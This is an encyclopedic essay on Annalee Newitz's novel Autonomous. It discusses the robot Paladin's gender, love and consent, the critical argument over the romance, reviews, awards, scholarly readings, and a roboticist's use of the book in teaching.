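Paladin never chose the pronoun "he". In the passages that FoAM transcribes, humans assign gender to bots by behaviour and job, so they call nearly every armoured military bot "he". They gave Paladin a gender before he had a name. Most bots answer to whatever pronoun their admins use, although some free bots pick their own. Murphy writes that Paladin at first prefers "he" and then asks for "she", which makes both pronouns sound more freely chosen than they were.

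When Eliasz proposes the pronoun "she", Paladin agrees in order to make things easier for him. Larrodera-Arcega puts "consents" in quotation marks because an indentured robot's programs make it want to please. Mandelo finds the scene uncomfortable for a more ordinary reason. He suspects several nonbinary readers will recognize the experience of giving up their own comfort over pronouns for a partner's sake.

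Paladin has no gender, so she gives up little by accepting the pronoun "she." But Eliasz takes it as confirmation that he loves a woman, and Paladin lets him believe it. She also doesn't tell him that she has no sensors where he kisses her. Nussbaum says Eliasz never really comes to understand the person he claims to love, and one reason is that Paladin keeps adjusting herself to suit him.

Larrodera-Arcega argues that Paladin later makes "she" her own. While she has the temporary key, she reviews her memories and reclaims the pronoun. The narrator keeps using it even though other humans still say "he", and even after Paladin loses the brain that was Eliasz's reason for using it. This is good evidence for the argument, but not conclusive, because Eliasz still wants her to be a woman.

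In *Science Fiction and the Limits of Narrativizing Environmental Digital Technologies*, Roine and Suoranta (2022) argue that "gender play" and romance plots keep novels about digital technology centred on humans. The criticism fits this part of *Autonomous*, in which a being without gender spends a lot of time managing a man's worries about gender.

### Whether an installed wish can become one's own

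Larrodera-Arcega makes a similar argument about Paladin's love. The Federation's software imposed the desire, but Paladin begins to shape it herself by finding the software, revisiting her experiences and giving them a new meaning.

A good argument for this view is that, as with Med's beliefs, an outside cause alone can't disqualify a wish, or nobody would have any wishes of their own. People can at most find out where a wish came from and see whether they still have it, and Paladin does this more thoroughly than any human could.

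But Paladin judges objeta with a mind that objeta helped to form, which raises Jenny's question again. Paladin's remaining affection also rests on memories she made while the programs were running. Retcon treats such memories as part of an addiction. By that standard, what she still feels in Vancouver could be an after-effect of the software.

Paladin's love surviving inspection is not enough to show that it is hers. She would also need time with the programs off, a mind that nobody else can edit, and somewhere else to go. She has none of these securely in Vancouver but has most of them after her release. Her decision to leave for Mars with Eliasz is therefore better evidence that the love is hers than anything she feels while the temporary key lasts. But even if she now endorses the relationship wholeheartedly, she may not have been able to refuse it when it began.

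Paladin imagines Bug saying that there are "no choices in slavery, nor true love" in a mind running the programs gdoggie and masterluv. She answers that such choices and love are all she has. That gives her a reason to make the most of them, but it doesn't show that Bug is wrong.

### The argument over the romance

Mandelo accepts that Paladin "in a sense, cannot consent" and admires Newitz's complex exploration of this. Nussbaum also thinks Newitz handles Paladin's side of the affair well, but she likes the romance less than she suspects Newitz wanted her to, and she ultimately agrees with Threezed about masters. In The Seattle Times, Nisi Shawl found that the relationship detracted from the novel because it so closely resembled the power relations of American slavery.

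Newitz clearly meant readers to think of slavery, since the sights in the novel's Las Vegas include "full-scale replica slave ships". It is still troubling that a story about an owned soldier and the man who commands her ends with the two happily together. The purchase of her contract makes that ending possible, but it takes up far less of the book than the affair that comes before it.

Murphy's reading of the affair is the most favourable. She sees sex as Paladin's way of asserting autonomy, by choosing something the bot's makers never programmed it for. Military bots aren't designed for sex with humans, but Paladin's makers did program the bot to want to please, and the affair starts long before Paladin can see or change that program. Murphy's reading would suit a relationship that began after the release.

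Harrison finds some hope in Eliasz, whose feelings he believes are real. Eliasz goes back for Paladin and isn't sure he had a choice, which Harrison takes as a reminder that no human is perfectly autonomous and that people are right to give up some freedom for one another. This is true of free people, but Paladin had no freedom to give up until her release.

Jenny calls Eliasz and Paladin "fascist thugs" who torture and kill people, mostly for intellectual property theft, never question it, and then get a happy future that their victims don't. Her objection has little to do with consent. While Paladin has the key, she can read any program in her mind, but she cares only about those behind her love for Eliasz, and afterwards she goes back to hunting Jack. The drones in Newitz's Budapest story needed an ethics program as well as root access before they stopped killing.

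## Reviews, awards and academic study

Most critics who reviewed *Autonomous* in 2017 and 2018 liked it, and many preferred its robots to its plot. Two months before publication, Publishers Weekly called it a "phenomenal debut" and predicted it would attract awards. Kirkus Reviews (2017) found it "strong and cerebral" but a little too open-ended. On the cover, the novelist Neal Stephenson compared the book to *Neuromancer*, William Gibson's 1984 novel about hackers, which did much to define cyberpunk. In *Degrees of Ownership*, Mandelo thought the praise from Stephenson and Gibson was apt because Newitz knows the cyberpunk tradition and deliberately departs from it.

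### Prose and pacing

El-Mohtar, who reviewed the novel for NPR, rarely folds down page corners, but she folded enough here to make the book almost twice as thick. She admired the "delicately turned prose" and called the novel a love letter to Canada, with its descriptions of Saskatchewan and a gruesome scene at a Tim Hortons. Stoddard was won over by the epigraph, which comes from a comic song, "The Last Saskatchewan Pirate". He laughed at it and promptly bought the song.

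In *Autonomous Review*, for Den of Geek, Kayti Burt gives the book four stars out of five but finds it slow to start. Burt didn't fold down a page until page 111, more than a third of the way through, and then couldn't stop. In *Autonomous is a sharp thriller about robotic freedom and patent piracy*, for The Verge, Robertson writes that Newitz's pared-down style makes the book a "lean thriller", but thinks it lingers too long over hackers' parties and exotic body modifications.

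The novel's party scenes also bothered Quentin Hardy, a former technology journalist then working at Google Cloud, who reviewed the book for Undark in *In 'Autonomous,' a Free Spirit Takes On a Dystopian World*. He objected that people in 2144 still get drunk and dance in dark clubs, and that Jack thinks in slang he expects to age as badly as "gadzooks". He would have preferred an indeterminate near future, which would have made the slang more believable but the robots even less plausible.

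Harrison's review in Strange Horizons ranks Newitz a little below Lauren Beukes and Ian McDonald as a stylist, though he finds the world "rich, varied, and consistently interesting". The novel's language about drugs confuses him. A medicine in "beta" suggests that drug companies now work like software companies, but the characters also talk about phase 1 clinical trials. "Cloned" Zacuity sounds as if it were grown from living cells, yet Jack takes it apart as if it were a mixture of simple chemicals. Some of this could be slang, but it is surprising in a novel by a science journalist who consulted experts.

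Critics disagreed most about the chase. Mandelo called the plot "fast and sharp", while Nussbaum thought the pursuit was the weakest part of the book and did little more than support its world-building. Jack learns what her pills have done, feels terrible and resolves to put it right, then goes through the same steps again a few chapters later. Nussbaum preferred the flashbacks, which show how an idealistic graduate student became a smuggler. Both critics have a point, because events move quickly but Jack's response to them hardly changes.

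### The characters

Hardy mainly objects that Newitz won't explore the moral consequences of Jack's choices. Jack kills a man on her submarine without remorse and shows little curiosity about why he was there. She accepts that she sold a drug she didn't understand, but mostly blames Zaxy. Nussbaum, however, sees Jack as racked with guilt. Hardy is too severe, since Jack risks her life to find a cure. But Jack ends the novel free to resume her old projects, and Jenny's complaint in *Book Review* that she never grows is harder to answer.

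Reviewers responded much better to Paladin. El-Mohtar laughed and cried at the robot's attempts to build a love life from first principles, with internet searches, advice from other bots and awkward experiments. Harrison found it "outright funny" when Paladin devotes a fifth of his processing power to looking up sexual terms and the rest to blowing things up. Burt and, in The Seattle Times, Shawl liked the scenes where bots talk among themselves with no humans present. Robertson thought Paladin's violence was one of the book's few real moral ambiguities, because it is hard to know whether to blame a likable robot or the IPC.

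Fewer critics found Eliasz convincing. Shawl called him an "affectless cipher". The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews believed in Paladin's feelings, because the bot is new to the world and has met little kindness, but suspected that any robot of the same type would have attracted Eliasz. Larrodera-Arcega's mention of his past relations with "other Paladins" gives this suspicion some support. The point of view also makes him less convincing. As Harrison notes, Newitz withholds Eliasz's thoughts until late in the novel, so for most of it readers know him only through a robot that is itself trying to understand him.

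### The ending

Kirkus Reviews seems divided about the ending. It calls the book too open-ended in its verdict, but in the review itself it finds the loose ends true to life, where villains often escape punishment. Mandelo admired the open-endedness. He was surprised that Newitz resolves none of the large social conflicts, and he liked being put in the position of an average person rather than a saviour. He found the result grim, though not necessarily nihilistic. Nussbaum was a little more hopeful, because the characters manage to gain "something resembling freedom".

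The ending suits the story, since a few chemists with one paper could not plausibly have brought down the patent system. But Jenny found it hollow because nobody in the book describes a better system in any detail. The law-abiding characters want university laboratories to invent drugs and give them away, but if those laboratories could keep up with the companies, Jack would have no reason to be a pirate. Newitz could have let the characters argue about what should replace patents without letting them bring down the system.

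### Awards

*Autonomous* won one award and was a finalist for three others, all within about five weeks in 2018.

*Autonomous* was first nominated for the Nebula for best novel. Members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America choose the winner from books published in the United States, as SCIFI.radio's *SFWA Announces 2016 Nebula Norton Bradbury Award Nominees* (2017) explains. In spring 2018, the anthologist Rich Horton reviewed the ballot and called the novel "exciting and scary and moving" in *Nebula Ballot Review* (2018). He had previously included Newitz's "Drones Don't Kill People" in his annual collection of the year's best stories. The award went to N. K. Jemisin's *The Stone Sky* at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 19 May, according to Locus' *2017 Nebula Awards Winners* (2018).

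Lambda Literary (2018) gave *Autonomous* its award for LGBTQ science fiction, fantasy and horror in New York on 4 June. Locus' *30th Annual Lambda Awards Winners* (2018) lists seven other finalists in the category, including Rivers Solomon's *An Unkindness of Ghosts* and Lara Elena Donnelly's *Amberlough*. The novel's only win was therefore for its LGBTQ content, which reviewers argued about most. But they argued mainly about Eliasz and Paladin, who are unusual in the book. Mandelo points out that Eliasz is the only character who struggles with whom he desires, and that gender hardly seems to matter to most of the other humans.

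Locus' *2018 Campbell Memorial Award Finalists* (2018) lists *Autonomous* among 13 finalists for the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, a jury prize for the best science fiction novel published in English in the previous year. The other finalists included Kim Stanley Robinson's *New York 2140* and David Walton's *The Genius Plague*, which won on 22 June (File 770, 2018).

That same weekend, in Seattle, the magazine *Locus* announced the results of its annual readers' poll. Theodora Goss's *The Strange Case of the Alchemist's Daughter*, which had also been on the Nebula ballot, won best first novel (Locus, 2018). *Autonomous* came second, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2018*, two places above George Saunders's *Lincoln in the Bardo*, which had won the Booker Prize the previous autumn.

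Glenn (2022), in *HADRON AGE SF (12)*, listed *Autonomous* among the 75 best science fiction adventures of 2004 to 2023 and compared its character Jack to Captain Nemo because both travel by private submarine.

### What scholars have used it for

Vint treats the novel mainly as a book about companies turning life into capital. Other scholars focus more on its narration and disagree about how far a human author can get from a human point of view.

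Hanna-Riikka Roine and Esko Suoranta compare *Autonomous* with Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013), whose narrator is the last surviving body of a starship's artificial mind. They start from the problem novelists face because novels usually need characters, while much digital technology now works through networks of machines, people and materials, and no single person perceives or controls what the whole network does.

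They argue that Leckie and Newitz deal with this by making three literary conventions literally true: the all-knowing narrator, the story told through a single character's perceptions, and the reader's access to characters' minds. In *Autonomous*, for example, Lee can open Paladin's mind and read it, much as a reader does, and Paladin reads Eliasz's desire from his blood flow.

Roine and Suoranta think these devices only partly succeed, because both novels still depend on quests, romances and stories of growing up, which are about individuals and what they want. The ending of *Autonomous* supports their view, since the Federation's network drops out of the story once the couple are free to leave together.

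Larrodera-Arcega is more optimistic. She works from critical posthumanism, the view that a person is the product of relations with other people, animals and machines rather than a self-contained individual. She also draws on queer theory, and she looks closely at who perceives each scene and at the order of the scenes.

The third-person narrator of *Autonomous* mostly keeps to what either Jack or Paladin perceives. Larrodera-Arcega argues that this puts an owned robot on the same level as a free human and makes readers compare them. Readers also have to perceive the world as Paladin does, with smells as separate molecules and emotions as heart rate and blood chemistry. They come to sympathise with the robot and to see human habits, such as sorting everyone by gender, as strange.

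She also connects the alternating chapters, which often retell the same stretch of time from the other side, with "queer temporality", the idea that queer lives often don't follow the expected sequence of marriage, children and inheritance. This part of her argument is weaker, because many thrillers switch between hunter and hunted, and the device alone doesn't make their sense of time queer. Her comparison of Jack and Paladin works just as well without this claim.

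Larrodera-Arcega also distinguishes two ways the novel's characters escape what their society has taught or programmed them to want. Drugs such as Zacuity and Retcon change desire chemically, which she considers powerful but reversible. Contact between humans and robots changes fewer people, but she thinks the change lasts. Her main evidence is Eliasz, who for the first time puts a robot's life ahead of a mission. The contrast is less clear than she suggests, because she also says Retcon has a lasting effect on the employees who took Zacuity the longest.

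The two articles differ most over the romance. Roine and Suoranta think it keeps the novel centred on humans, while Larrodera-Arcega thinks it begins to break down human categories. The bots' conversations with each other, which Burt and Shawl enjoyed, may support Larrodera-Arcega's reading better than the romance does, because in those scenes the bots don't have to understand or reassure a human.

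### Readers who work on or write about AI

Robin Murphy, a roboticist who uses science fiction to teach her subject, tells readers not to let reviews about robot sex put them off the novel. She uses Paladin's relationship with Eliasz to explain why human language is hard for machines. Besides working out a sentence's grammar, a listener needs common ground, or knowledge shared with the speaker, and an up-to-date model of what the speaker believes, wants and intends.

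Murphy's example is a conversation about the novel. One person says that *Autonomous* is up for a Nebula, and the other asks, "Are you going to Pittsburgh?" The reply makes sense only if both know where the ceremony is. Murphy mistakenly places the ceremony at Worldcon, but the example still works because two people who shared her mistake would understand each other.

People convey a lot through tone, pace, gaze, posture and distance, and Paladin spends much of the novel learning to read these signals in Eliasz. Murphy thought Newitz was right to make faces the hardest signal to read. In 2018 she considered computer vision far from solved, so borrowing the visual circuits of a human brain seemed sensible to her. Robots in the novel without a human brain must rely on posture and stress in the voice, as real robots did at the time.

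In Autonomous, faces and emotions are the only things Paladin's computer can't handle. By January 2026 this had become one of the book's more dated guesses. Jenny, who compared the novel's AI with real AI, was amused by it, since machines have improved at both about as fast as AI has improved overall.

Jenny also noticed that every AI in the novel has a body, with no chatbots, coding agents or minds that live on a network. Only one robot has its mind moved into a stationary device, and it dislikes the change. The fact that every AI has a body helps to explain why Roine and Suoranta find the book so centred on individuals. It also supports the case for indenture, because a company that could copy a mind would struggle to claim that each copy owed it ten years of work.

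### Newitz's later fiction

Newitz continued to write about robots after *Autonomous*, and their story "When Robot and Crow Saved East St. Louis", which Slate published in December 2018, won the Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award for the best short fiction of that year, according to Locus' *2019 Campbell and Sturgeon Awards Winners* (2019). They wrote again about minds that are owned or only partly free in *The Terraformers* (2023) and *Automatic Noodle* (2025).
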